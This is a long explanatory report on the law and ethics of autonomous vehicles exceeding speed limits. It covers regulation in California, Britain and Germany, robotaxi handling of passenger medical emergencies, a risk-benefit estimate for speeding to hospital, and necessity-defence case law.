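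On the notice, the officer records the alleged violation, the time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the automated system was engaged. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer has marked it as urgent because the driving looked dangerous. Unlike a ticket, the notice carries no fine under either section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code or the department's rule on notices. Under the statute, a notice also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute it.

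The department told reporters that it would investigate each notice and could restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company couldn't fix the problem (The Washington Times, 2026). It can demand the car's speed, acceleration and braking commands, along with camera footage. A single notice for doing 68 in a 65 zone would probably lead to nothing, but a hundred notices for doing 75 would give the department good evidence that speeding was company policy.

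California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also allows penalties short of a full ban. The department can limit the fleet's size, hours or roads, or require a person in each car. It can do so immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. The freeway ban took effect five days after the Waymo car tried to pass the traffic break.

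Before a company can offer rides, it must certify that its software is designed to obey all traffic laws that apply where it operates, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of people in the car or other road users. It must also update the software by the date any change in those laws takes effect, and keep its maps current. The certificate contains no allowance for what police usually tolerate or for the speed of other traffic.

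The merge at 66 mph would probably fit the exception, because every lawful plan was more dangerous. Driving at 65 on an open road with a 55 mph limit would be much harder to justify. The company would have to show that the extra speed was necessary and made people safer, when the car could have stayed at 55 in the right-hand lane. Even a justified exception applies only to what the company certifies and doesn't change the Vehicle Code, so an officer could still issue a notice.

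Another rule requires a company to get the department's approval before raising its cars' maximum speed more than 15 mph above the figure in its permit. A company approved for 65 mph could therefore raise the maximum to 75 without a new application for the speed increase alone, but the certificate would still require it to obey the limit on each road.

### Britain and Germany

In a 2018 public consultation, the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland asked whether an automated car should ever exceed the speed limit within the tolerances that police already accept. The replies were divided, and Parliament did not write a speed margin into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

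Under the Act, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. A car travels legally if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. This standard allows for an occasional error, such as missing a sign behind a tree. It is a poor basis for deliberately exceeding the limit, because a car programmed to do 35 in every 30 zone would commit an offence on most trips.

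The Act also requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which regulators must use to judge whether a car is safe and legal enough. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average driver, who may well be speeding, so a company would be wrong to use the traffic around its cars as the standard.

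The authorised self-driving entity, usually the company that developed the system, is responsible for how the car drives. Regulators can fine it or order it to change the software. A person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted if the car speeds while driving itself. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

German law has covered driverless operation since July 2021, and it is more explicit about obedience. The Road Traffic Act requires the car to comply with traffic rules by itself. If the car can continue only by breaking a rule, it must stop safely and suggest manoeuvres to a human technical supervisor, who can approve one remotely. This works when a double-parked van blocks the lane, because the car can wait for an answer. The procedure gives a company no grounds for exceeding the speed limit in ordinary traffic, because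 the car can always continue at a lawful speed.

German law makes a vehicle's registered keeper liable for the risk of operating it, so a victim can claim compensation without proving that the car drove carelessly. Bergmann (2026) gives this rule as an example of liability without fault in a lecture on automated driving. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car can claim from the keeper whether the car was doing 30 km/h or 40. Speeding may still matter if the victim was partly to blame, or if the keeper wants to recover the money from the manufacturer.

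A supervisor could not approve the merge at 66 mph within four seconds. The German Act also requires a system that avoids accidents and gives human life the highest priority, and a manufacturer might cite that provision to defend the extra 1 mph. But the Act does not mention exceeding the speed limit, while California's certificate has a written exception for safety. In Britain, rarely exceeding the limit by 1 mph would be compatible with an acceptably low risk of offending, but the company would have to show regulators that it was rare.

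## What a driverless taxi does when a passenger falls ill

A passenger with chest pain in an ordinary taxi can tell the driver, who can look at him, turn towards a hospital and decide how fast to go. In a robotaxi, the software keeps driving while company staff talk to the passenger and a 911 dispatcher sends an ambulance. If the destination has to change, the passenger may have to enter the new one himself. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, which Amazon owns, all give riders ways to get help, but none of them appears to offer a way to make the car go faster.

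### Calling for help

Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) tells riders to call 911 in an emergency before contacting Tesla. Waymo directs riders with urgent needs to Support, though they can also call 911 from their phone or the Waymo app. The app's 911 button also sends Support an urgent notification, and staff may then call into the car. Waymo describes the button as a tool for riders who feel threatened, but it would work just as well for a rider with chest pain.

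Zoox riders can press an "emergency call" button above their seat, on the screen or in the app. This connects them to a Zoox representative, who contacts the emergency services if necessary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*.

Calling the company first puts an extra person between the patient and the emergency dispatcher, who can coach someone in the car through first aid. But the company knows exactly where the car is, which a frightened passenger may not. Waymo's app button is a sensible compromise because it alerts both the company and the dispatcher.

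Company staff can then talk to the passenger through the car's speakers and watch through the cabin camera. At Waymo, the people who talk to riders work separately from the remote assistants who advise the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number on duty at about 70 assistants for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants include an Event Response Team in the United States, which coordinates with paramedics and police.

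### When the passenger cannot ask

A passenger who loses consciousness cannot press a button, and the car will continue to its destination. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride in Los Angeles. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers, then called 911, and firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended. It is unclear how much of that hour passed before anyone noticed he was still in the car. Kasendar was fine, but someone in cardiac arrest would have needed help within minutes.

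The companies have published little about how their cars recognise a medical problem. Waymo says staff can look at cabin footage when they detect "unusual activity", but doesn't explain what counts as unusual. Tesla's cabin camera tracks whether anyone is in the car. The car's microphone sends sound to Tesla when a rider asks for support or the car detects a "safety event", and an operator may then review a short recording. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) gives collisions and airbag deployment as examples of safety-critical events. A passenger who slumps quietly in his seat might not set off any alert.

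### The sleepers of Austin

Police and firefighters in Austin, Texas, call unresponsive robotaxi passengers "sleepers". The city recorded 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. Roger Patterson, a commander with the local ambulance service, said only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, but San Francisco has not released its own figures.

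In these calls, a remote assistant must tell sleep from collapse through a camera and a speaker, which is hard because the assistant cannot shake the passenger by the shoulder as a taxi driver could. If the assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Crews therefore answered about 32 calls that did not lead to hospital for each one that did. Patterson told the city council that the calls were "very resource-heavy".

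Staff could save the crews many of these trips by spending longer trying to wake each passenger, but the few who were seriously ill would then wait longer for an ambulance. A breathing sensor would be a better solution. Some new cars already use radar to detect a sleeping child on the back seat. A similar device might show a remote assistant that a silent passenger is breathing, but it could not distinguish sleep from unconsciousness.

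David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, argues that the company's cars can be safer in an emergency than a taxi whose driver may not know how to respond. This is plausible when the passenger needs someone to call 911. But even an untrained driver can check for breathing and, with a dispatcher's help, start chest compressions. A robotaxi passenger travelling alone has nobody to do this until an ambulance arrives.

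The 3% figure is also uncertain. If three of the 99 passengers went to hospital, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 1% to 9%. Some of the others may have been ill too, because paramedics can treat people on the spot and patients can refuse to go to hospital. The count includes only cases where someone called 911, so it leaves out any sick passenger whom nobody noticed.

The Austin figures contain almost no information about passengers who ask for help. Someone who presses the support button and describes chest pain is awake and has reported a symptom, unlike a man asleep after a night out. If he calls 911 himself, he would not be counted as a sleeper. The figures therefore don't show that 97% of passengers who report an emergency don't need a hospital. They also don't show how many healthy people would claim to be ill if doing so made the car go faster.

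### Stopping, continuing or turning towards a hospital

Once someone knows the passenger is ill, the car can stop and wait for an ambulance, continue to its destination or head for a hospital. In Tesla's Cybercab, a rider can touch Pull Over on the screen or press a Stop button between the ceiling lights, which ends the ride and connects them to Support. The car then looks for a safe place to pull over, which may take longer on a highway.

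Tesla's riders can change the destination in the app. Waymo's riders can too, according to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. A passenger too ill to use a phone depends on the company's staff. Tesla said in a March 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey that its remote operators can change the destination and unlock the doors.

Remote staff cannot drive the car to hospital at speed. Tesla's operators may take direct control only as a last resort, when the car is stationary or barely moving, and the software limits them to 10 mph. Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that its staff never drive the cars remotely. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Zoox's staff can suggest a path, but the software decides whether and how to follow it.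 The software would therefore have to do any speeding, no matter who had the authority to allow it.

Tesla's Model Y robotaxi is programmed to park if a passenger's seat belt comes unbuckled, and a Tesla representative has to review the incident before the car can drive itself again. A woman who unbuckles to help her sick husband on the way to hospital could therefore stop the car. Staff may be able to restart it quickly, but it would help passengers to know about the rule in advance.

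The best hospital may also be outside the area where the taxi can go, though an ambulance could still drive there. Tesla's riders can choose only destinations within the company's service area, and Waymo's cars can drive without a human only in areas where Waymo has tested them.

### The birth in San Francisco

On 8 December 2025, a woman in labour took a Waymo to the University of California, San Francisco medical centre and gave birth on the way. Waymo said its Rider Support team detected "unusual activity", called to check on the rider and alerted 911 (Har, 2025, *A San Francisco woman just gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi*). Meanwhile, the car kept driving to the hospital, according to 6abc's *Passenger gives birth in Waymo on way to San Francisco hospital* (2025), and it arrived before the emergency services.

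The Washington Times (2025) quotes a hospital spokeswoman confirming that "the mother and baby came to our hospital". Everything else about the ride comes from Waymo, because the mother did not give interviews.

Waymo declined to explain how it learned that something was wrong. According to its statement, the support team noticed, but the Los Angeles Times, citing NBC News, reports that the vehicle did. The difference matters for future passengers because software could raise the alarm on every ride, while an employee may not happen to look at the right moment again. Waymo says its remote assistants do not watch the cars continuously, which makes an automatic alert more likely, although Rider Support may work differently.

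The woman was already going to the hospital, so the car did not need a new destination. Waymo reported no change of route or speed. Two months later it told Markey that its system drives while "strictly adhering to posted speed limits", so the car probably drove as it would have for any other passenger.

The car's arrival before the ambulance does not show that it was quick, because it had a head start. It was already on its way to the hospital when staff called 911, while the ambulance crew still had to set out and would have had to find a moving car. A passenger who fell ill on the way to a restaurant would not have had that advantage. The birth was at least the second in a Waymo, after one in Phoenix, but a few cases cannot show whether continuing is generally better than stopping. That depends mainly on how far away the ambulance and the hospital are, and on what paramedics could do before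 the patient reached the hospital.

### Getting the door open

If staff decide to stop the car, paramedics have to find it and get in. Waymo and Tesla program their cars to pull over when an emergency vehicle follows with its lights flashing. The paramedics can then call a 24-hour hotline and ask the company to unlock the doors.

Waymo's *Emergency response guide and law enforcement interaction protocol* (2024) tells responders to break a window if the doors are locked and they need to get in immediately. They should then keep a door open, because the car will not drive itself until every door is shut. A Zoox has an emergency handle behind glass to the right of the doors. Zoox (2025) tells responders to break the glass, then pull the handle and the door at the same time. A remote operator can play this instruction through the vehicle's speakers.

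A Tesla robotaxi automatically unlocks its doors after a serious collision. When an emergency vehicle pulls it over, it lowers the front windows and connects the cabin to Tesla's staff, but it automatically unlocks the doors only if the car is empty. If a passenger is unconscious, a paramedic can ask Tesla's representative through the open window to unlock the doors. Tesla also wants responders to wait for confirmation that the car can no longer drive itself before doing much else.

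These differences between companies could delay first responders. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo operates, wants all the companies to adopt one procedure. He said firefighters on a four-minute response cannot be expected to look up which company's vehicle they are approaching. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person. Texas will require robotaxi operators to have emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), but separate company plans would not provide the single procedure Dwiggins wants.

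### When the driver falls ill

A robotaxi can keep going with an unconscious passenger. In a car with a supervised system, the person who falls ill may be responsible for the driving, so the software has to react when the driver stops responding. In Europe, UN Regulation 171 requires the system to give an inattentive driver increasingly urgent warnings, and to stop the car if the driver still does not respond. Simpler systems stop in their lane, while more capable ones can move to the side of the road first. Some carmakers' systems also call the emergency services.

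A driver who collapses should therefore end up at the roadside rather than at a hospital. The drivers who say a supervised car took them to hospital had stayed conscious. In 2016, Joshua Neally, a lawyer from Missouri, told Slate that he had felt severe chest pain on the highway, caused by a blood clot in his lung. Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, kept his car on the highway for about 20 miles, and he drove the last stretch to the hospital himself. Other Tesla owners have told similar stories on social media.

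These are anecdotes, and they come from people who survived. A driver who passed out or crashed on the way is less likely to have told his story as a success for the software. Neally might have received treatment sooner if he had pulled over and called an ambulance. Autopilot required him to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, which is difficult for someone with a blood clot in his lung.

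## What speeding to a hospital gains and costs

The passenger with chest pain in the opening example is ten minutes from a hospital at the speed limit, or about 8 km if the limit is 50 km/h. Driving 8 km takes 9.6 minutes at a steady 50 km/h and 7.4 minutes at 65 km/h, so speeding saves 2.2 minutes.

A car in a city rarely holds a steady speed, because it stops at red lights and queues behind traffic. If it can do 65 km/h on only 60% of the route (4.8 km), speeding saves 1.3 minutes. The real saving may be even smaller, since a car that reaches a red light sooner waits there longer.

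### What ambulances gain from lights and sirens

Ambulances provide the best check on these figures because crews drive urgently with some patients and normally with others. An urgent ambulance can exceed the limit and pass red lights, and other drivers move aside for it, so a robotaxi that only exceeded the limit should save less time.

More than a dozen studies found that using lights and sirens saves an average of between 42 seconds and 3.8 minutes, according to *Joint Statement on Lights & Siren Vehicle Operations on Emergency Medical Services* (Kupas, Zavadsky and colleagues, 2022). Several national ambulance, fire and emergency-medicine organisations back the statement.

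In Denmark, only ambulances on the most urgent runs may break traffic rules. *Effect of urgency level on prehospital emergency transport times* (Valentin, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) compared 10,939 trips to hospital with Google Maps estimates for the same routes under similar conditions. The most urgent ambulances were 2.4 minutes faster than the estimate on trips under 10 km and 4.7 minutes faster on trips of 10 to 20 km. The recorded times include about 1.8 minutes before the ambulance set off, so the saving on the road was closer to 4 minutes on the shorter trips. That is about three times what the robotaxi would save, which suggests that much of an ambulance's advantage comes from running red lights and passing queues.

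Few patients seem to need the minutes saved. Kupas and colleagues report that only 6.9% of responses with lights and sirens led to a potentially lifesaving treatment by the crew. Some ambulance services now use lights and sirens for as few as 20% to 33% of medical calls, with no discernible harm to patients.

Urgent driving also causes crashes. In American records from 2016, ambulances carrying a patient had 17.1 crashes per 100,000 trips with lights and sirens and 7.0 without. After adjustment for other differences between the trips, the odds of a crash were nearly three times as high with lights and sirens. One survey estimated that for every crash involving an emergency vehicle, there are about four "wake effect" collisions, in which the passing vehicle causes a crash between other vehicles. A speeding robotaxi would have no siren to startle other drivers, but also none to warn them that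 it was coming.

### What a minute is worth to the patient

In cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood and the patient loses consciousness within seconds. Every minute's delay in using a defibrillator cuts the chance of survival by 10% to 12%, according to earlier research cited in *Effectiveness of a network of automatically activated trained volunteers*, the plan for a Spanish study. Chest compressions from a bystander can double or triple the chance of survival. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* used an Amsterdam registry of 3,723 patients whose collapse somebody witnessed. The first shock stopped the abnormal rhythm in 93% of patients when it came within six minutes of the emergency call, compared with 75% when it came later.

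In a heart attack, a clot blocks an artery that supplies the heart muscle, and doctors usually reopen the artery with a small balloon (angioplasty). The heart is still beating, so minutes matter less. *Impact of Total Ischemic Time on Clinical Outcomes* cites an estimate by De Luca and colleagues that each half-hour of delay raises the risk of dying within a year by 7.5%. If the effect is even over time, one minute of delay raises the risk by a relative 0.25%, so a 7% risk would become 7.02%.

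The study that cites De Luca followed its patients for a year and found more deaths after longer delays, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only six patients with long delays (7.2%) died, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Earlier findings on delay and death are mixed for patients in shock after a heart attack, according to Saito, Inohara and colleagues (2024) in *Door-to-Balloon Time and Mortality in STEMI With Cardiogenic Shock*.

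Most of the delay in treating a heart attack also happens off the road. Patients in *The effects of prehospital system delays on the treatment efficacy* typically waited 71 minutes before calling for help, took another 59 minutes to reach hospital and waited 35 more for treatment. Speeding would cut this 165-minute total by less than 1%.

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Doctors can sometimes pull the clot out, and one study estimated that each minute saved before this procedure gives the patient another week of independent life. *Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke* (Wham, Nicke and colleagues, 2026) cites that estimate, but only about 6% of the 3,161 American stroke patients it covers had the procedure. Averaged over all the patients, saving 1.3 minutes would add about half a day of independent life per patient.

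Lights and sirens cut the patients' journeys by 2.7 minutes and halved the wait for a brain scan after they arrived. They did not shorten the wait for clot-dissolving drugs or clot removal, and patients were no better off when they left hospital. But Wham and colleagues measured those waits from the hospital door, which leaves out the time saved on the road. They also adjusted the comparison of outcomes for transport time, which removes much of any benefit from faster driving. Transport time itself had no detectable effect on outcomes, but a study of this size could not detect a benefit averaging about a day per patient.

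The evidence on severe bleeding comes mainly from injuries. *Prehospital Care Post-Road-Crash*, a research review, describes a Spanish study of more than 1,400 road accidents in which medical help arriving ten minutes sooner was associated with a one-third lower probability of death. The study looked at past accidents, and those that ambulances reach quickly may differ in other ways, such as being closer to a good hospital. It also measured how soon help reached the victim, not how soon the victim reached a hospital.

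Childbirth has no comparable per-minute figure. For most women who give birth on the way to hospital, like the Waymo passenger in San Francisco, having someone there to help matters more than speed. Speed matters more when there are complications such as heavy bleeding. *Impact of COVID-19 on emergency medical services utilization and severity* quotes guidance that Mayo Clinic ambulance crews may consider lights and sirens in cases including obstetric emergencies, severe trauma and serious heart or brain conditions.

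### When stopping is better than driving faster

A passenger in cardiac arrest needs chest compressions and a defibrillator straight away. If he is alone and collapses at the start of the 8 km trip, he will go without either for over seven minutes, even if the car travels at a steady 65 km/h. It would be better for the car to stop where a bystander or an ambulance crew can reach him, ideally next to a building with a public defibrillator.

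The car could also drive towards an ambulance. If the ambulance leaves the hospital 1.5 minutes after the call and comes down the same road at 65 km/h while the car continues at 50 km/h, they meet five minutes after the call. The passenger reaches paramedics 2.4 minutes sooner than if the car had driven to the hospital at 65 km/h, and the car stays within the limit.

Meeting an ambulance is less useful if the patient needs treatment that only a hospital can give, because crews take time to examine and load a patient. In the stroke study, even ambulances that then used lights and sirens left the scene within the 15-minute target only 61% of the time. A patient with a stab wound or a stroke could lose far more time this way than speeding would save, so the car should probably keep going if it is already close to the right hospital. *Driving the ambulance*, a review of research on ambulance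 driving, reports evidence that time at the scene may affect survival more than the total time before reaching hospital. It suggests further research on whether crews could leave the scene sooner and then drive more slowly.

Choosing the right hospital can save more time than speeding. In *Impact of the Type of First Medical Contact*, an observational study of one city's heart attack patients, those who first went to a hospital without angioplasty waited 42 minutes longer for treatment than those who went straight to one that offered it. That delay is about 30 times the 1.3 minutes saved by speeding. However, deaths in hospital did not differ significantly between the two groups after adjustment for differences between the patients.

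In a Korean study cited in *Did inter-hospital transfer reduce mortality in patients with acute myocardial infarction*, patients who had to change hospitals spent a median of 50 minutes at the first one and 32 minutes on the way to the second.

Calling ahead helps too. Stroke patients waited 31% less time for a scan when the ambulance crew had warned the hospital. A robotaxi company could make the same call while the car keeps to the speed limit, although the hospital may act less readily on its report than on a paramedic's.

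### Patients who arrive by car

People with serious injuries often reach hospital without an ambulance, and many of them survive. *Temporal Trends in Mortality from Gunshot Wounds* examined the records of 355,913 American gunshot patients from 2007 to 2021. Of those who came by private vehicle, 4.0% died, compared with 19.1% of those who came by ambulance.

The ambulance patients had worse injuries, which explains some of the gap. Their death rate was still higher after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but hospital records may not include every reason people call an ambulance instead of getting into a friend's car. Someone who can walk to a car may have a better chance of surviving than another patient with the same injury score.

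In Philadelphia, police officers often drive shooting and stabbing victims to hospital. Winter, Hynes and colleagues studied 3,313 of these victims (*Association of Police Transport With Survival Among Patients With Penetrating Trauma*, 2021) and found that those with similar injuries had similar death rates within 24 hours, whether police or an ambulance had brought them. The most severely injured were more likely to arrive alive if police had driven them. This supports leaving immediately when a patient needs surgery, but it does not show what an ordinary car could do, because police cars have sirens.

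A study in Oman pointed the other way, according to *What is known about the quality of out-of-hospital emergency medical services*. There, 8.1% of injured patients who came without an ambulance died, compared with 5.3% of those who came in one, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. All these studies compare cars with ambulances, so they don't test the choice a robotaxi would face, between speeding and keeping to the limit.

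### The added risk of killing someone

The chance that speeding saves the patient has to outweigh the chance that it kills somebody. That second chance can be estimated with the Power Model, on these assumptions:

- The car does 65 km/h instead of 50 on 4.8 km of the route and saves 1.3 minutes.
- At 50, it causes deaths at the average rate for American traffic. FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives the latest federal estimate as 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles.
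- Deaths rise with the 5.5th power of speed, the newest estimate by Elvik and colleagues, and one car's risk follows the same curve as that of traffic as a whole.

At 50 km/h, the expected number of deaths over 4.8 km is 3.0 × 10⁻⁸, or one in every 33 million trips. Speeding adds

3.0 × 10⁻⁸ × (1.3^5.5 − 1) = 9.8 × 10⁻⁸

which is one extra death in about 10 million trips. Using the death rate for the whole of 2025, which NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts at 1.10, would raise the added risk by 8%.

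The exponent is a bigger source of doubt. Elvik's older exponent for fatal crashes in towns, 2.6, gives one extra death in 34 million trips. Three sets of studies on roads where traffic averaged around 55 km/h produced exponents from 1.4 to 10.3, some for deaths and some for injury crashes. The highest gives one extra death in 2.4 million trips.

Ambulance records provide a check that doesn't depend on the Power Model. NHTSA's *Analysis of Ground Ambulance Crash Data From 2012 to 2018* counted an average of 24.7 fatal ambulance crashes a year in the United States, of which 28%, or about seven a year, happened with lights and sirens on. American ambulances make roughly 14 million responses a year with lights and sirens, so about one in two million involves a fatal crash. This rate is higher than the robotaxi estimate, but it includes the whole risk of the trip, not just the risk added by urgent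 driving, and urgent ambulances also go through red lights. About 60% of the people killed were outside the ambulance.

Fatal ambulance crashes are much rarer in Japan than in the United States. *Driving Ambulances Safely* found two fatal crashes in 59.2 million dispatches over ten years, or about one in 30 million. The estimate of one in 10 million lies between the American and Japanese figures.

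### How many claims have to be real

Some passengers would claim an emergency because they were late or frightened by a harmless pain. Let p be the share of claims that are real, g the chance that arriving sooner saves a real patient's life, and r the added risk that speeding kills someone. Speeding saves lives on balance if p × g is greater than r, which means p must exceed r/g.

The table uses an r of one in 10 million. For cardiac arrest, it assumes that 5% of patients would survive the lawful drive and that each minute's delay cuts survival by 10%. For severe bleeding, it takes the 4.0% death rate of gunshot patients who arrived by private vehicle and spreads the Spanish study's one-third reduction evenly over ten minutes. For a heart attack, it applies De Luca's estimate to a 7.2% risk of dying within a year.

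| Emergency | Chance that 1.3 minutes saves the patient | Share of claims that must be real |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest, no chest compressions | 1 in 130 | 1 in 76,000 |
| Severe bleeding | 1 in 560 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Heart attack | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 2,400 |

For stroke patients, the benefit of speeding is independence rather than survival, so it needs a different measure. If each person killed loses 40 years of life, the added risk takes away an average of two minutes of life per trip. A real stroke patient gains about half a day of independence. If a day of independence counts as much as a day of life, about one claim in 370 has to be real for the benefit to match the added risk.

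At average crash rates, the benefits of speeding therefore far outweigh the risks in the gravest cases. Even if 999 of every 1,000 passengers who claimed a heart attack were lying or mistaken, speeding for all of them would save more people than it killed. The share of genuine claims is probably much higher than one in 1,000. ImageTrend's *Lights and Sirens Usage Across the Nation* (2021) reports that 3% of American patients whom ambulances attended after 911 calls were in a critical condition and another 20% were emergency cases. Its figures come from the records of a company that sells software to ambulance services.

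The margin is so wide because fatal crashes are extremely rare per trip, while heart attacks and severe bleeding often kill. Counting injuries would shrink it, since crashes injure far more people than they kill. If the injuries that go with each death counted as much as nine more deaths, one heart attack claim in 240 would have to be real.

The estimates of benefit are also weaker than they look in the table. De Luca measured delays in half-hours, and nobody has shown that a single minute has a thirtieth of the effect. If a patient arrives 1.3 minutes sooner but the treatment team is not ready, the benefit may be zero, and the risk would then be unjustified even if every claimed emergency were real. The cardiac arrest figure compares a fast drive with a slow one, but the passenger would have a better chance if the car stopped where someone could start chest compressions.

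### Untested cars and crowded streets

The average crash rate comes from millions of human drivers on every kind of road. A driverless car doing 65 in a 50 zone could be much more dangerous than that average suggests if its software had never driven above the limit. It might misjudge how soon it will reach a junction, or plan to brake too late for the higher speed. Waymo's good safety record doesn't show how safe its cars would be when speeding, because it comes from driving almost entirely within the limit.

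If an untested car were ten times as likely to kill someone at 65 as the Power Model implies, the added risk would rise to one death in about 800,000 trips. For speeding to be worth the risk, one heart attack claim in 190 would then have to be real, instead of one in 2,400. The factor of ten is invented, since there are no data to estimate it from.

Streets full of pedestrians change the result in a similar way. With the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier examples, a car stops in 26 metres from 50 km/h and 40 metres from 65 km/h. If a child steps out 27 metres ahead, the car doing 50 stops just short of her, while the car doing 65 hits her at about 45 km/h. The national death rate includes driving on freeways, where nobody is on foot, so it is a poor measure of the risk on streets around a school at the end of the day. If such streets have ten times the average rate of deaths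 per mile, another invented factor, one heart attack claim in 240 has to be real.

If the car is untested and the streets are crowded, the factors multiply, and at least one heart attack claim in 19 (about 5%) has to be real for speeding to save as many people as it kills. If only 3% of the claims were real, the same as the share of critical patients among 911 calls, speeding would kill more people than it saved. For severe bleeding, one real claim in 140 would still be enough.

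## Whether an emergency may lift the limit, and who decides

In his Atlantic essay *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, the philosopher Patrick Lin writes that drivers may have a legitimate reason to speed in an emergency. He asks whether a robot car should refuse to break the law even then.

Lin thinks programming a car to "slavishly follow the law" might be foolish and dangerous. But he holds programmers more responsible than drivers for bad outcomes, because programmers have time to get a decision right, while people may forgive a driver for a bad split-second one.

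At average crash rates, speeding for passengers who report a grave emergency would save more lives than it took, even if most of the reports were false. But the law might not excuse it, and it might be unfair to people outside the car. Someone also has to decide which reports to believe.

### The defence of necessity

Courts usually excuse someone who broke a rule to prevent a greater harm only if serious harm was imminent, the accused had no lawful way to prevent it, and the response was proportionate. The wording of these conditions varies between countries.

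Criminal Solicitors Melbourne's *Defence of Necessity* describes the necessity defence set out in a 1981 ruling in the Australian state of Victoria. The accused must have acted to prevent irreparable harm to himself or someone he had a duty to protect, honestly believed on reasonable grounds that the danger was imminent, and done no more than was reasonably necessary. The law firm's example is speeding in a medical emergency. Victoria has since replaced this defence with a statutory one.

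In England, only a threat of death or serious injury can excuse reckless driving, according to *Regina v Conway* (1988). Later that year, the judges in *Regina v Martin (Colin)* gave the example of a disqualified driver whose wife has a heart attack while driving him through remote countryside. He takes the wheel because she needs to get to hospital instantly. The remote setting matters because in a city he could call an ambulance or ask someone else to drive.

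In New South Wales, once a driver has raised a basis for the defence of necessity, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Condom Mercy Mission and the Defence of Necessity*. English courts that reject the defence can sometimes still reduce the penalty for "special reasons", which The National Archives' *Ashton v Crown Prosecution Service* defines as mitigating circumstances that fall short of a defence.

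### Drivers who sped to help a patient

In 1987, the appellate department of a California superior court upheld Ronald Morris's conviction for reckless driving, although he had argued at trial that he believed his girlfriend was having a miscarriage. He had ridden his motorcycle through Ventura so fast that a police officer doing about 70 mph could not catch up. He also ran a red light and a stop sign and used the bicycle lane to overtake cars. He did not mention his girlfriend to the officer who stopped him. The court reasoned that he could have phoned for help. An ambulance would also have warned other road users with its lights and siren.

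The judges were more sympathetic to drivers who fall ill or have a sick passenger. Commenting on a case they did not have to decide, they said such a driver should be allowed to argue necessity, and that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

A Scottish driver sped towards the next motorway service area after his passenger suddenly shouted out in pain. Casemine's *Moss v. Howdle*, a summary of the 1997 appeal, reports that the court accepted that illness can create a necessity and that a driver may act to save a companion. The court still upheld the speeding conviction because he could have pulled over to find out what was wrong. He had also considered using a mobile phone but had not.

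Austrian judges have reached different results on different facts. In 1990, the country's Administrative Court rejected a plea of necessity from a driver whose passenger was having an asthma attack, because the driver had not checked whether an ambulance was available, according to the Austrian legal database JUSLINE (*RS Vwgh 1990/5/11 90/18/0004*, 1990). In 2003, an Upper Austrian tribunal dropped a speeding case in which the driver's spouse, who had throat cancer, had a coughing fit and feared suffocating, according to JUSLINE.

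Another Austrian ruling excused a driver taking a woman to hospital because her life was in immediate danger and only a fast arrival could save her. It also held that a mistaken belief in an emergency can excuse speeding if the mistake was not careless (JUSLINE summary). But a driver with stomach flu who needed a toilet lost his case, although obeying the limit would have added 4.5 minutes to his journey (JUSLINE).

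In 2021 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf rejected a necessity defence from a doctor who had sped while driving his pregnant wife to hospital, even though her life was in danger. He said he had wanted to spare the ambulance service. According to IWW's *Rechtfertigung der Geschwindigkeitsüberschreitung durch Notstand*, the court held that speeding must be a suitable way of averting the danger. A robotaxi company would have to pass the same test, which is difficult if speeding saves only about a minute.

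In 1980, Swiss judges cleared a driver of a gross traffic violation after he drove at 120 km/h in a 60 km/h zone while taking a neighbour with an unbearable headache to hospital, according to Zwischengas, a site for classic-car enthusiasts.

These cases suggest that a robotaxi company would struggle to prove it had no lawful alternative. The Scottish driver could have pulled over to ask what was wrong. A robotaxi's remote support staff can ask while the car is moving, call an ambulance and give its crew the car's exact location. The cases do not show how often the defence succeeds, since police may let drivers go in the clearest emergencies.

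The defence would be stronger if a passenger were bleeding heavily two minutes from a hospital and the nearest ambulance were 15 minutes away. A danger from traffic would fit the defence even better. DriveSmartBC's *CASE LAW* reports that a Canadian appeal judge acquitted a man who drove at 81 km/h in a 50 km/h zone to get past a driver who kept pulling in front of him and braking. A car's sensors could record that kind of danger but not confirm chest pain.

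### Why an ambulance may speed

Ambulance crews don't usually have to argue necessity, because the law conditionally exempts them from speed limits. California's Vehicle Code exempts an authorised emergency vehicle when it is answering an emergency call, displays a red light at the front and sounds its siren as reasonably necessary. The crew must still drive with due regard for everyone's safety. British law lifts the limit for ambulance work when obeying it would likely hinder that work.

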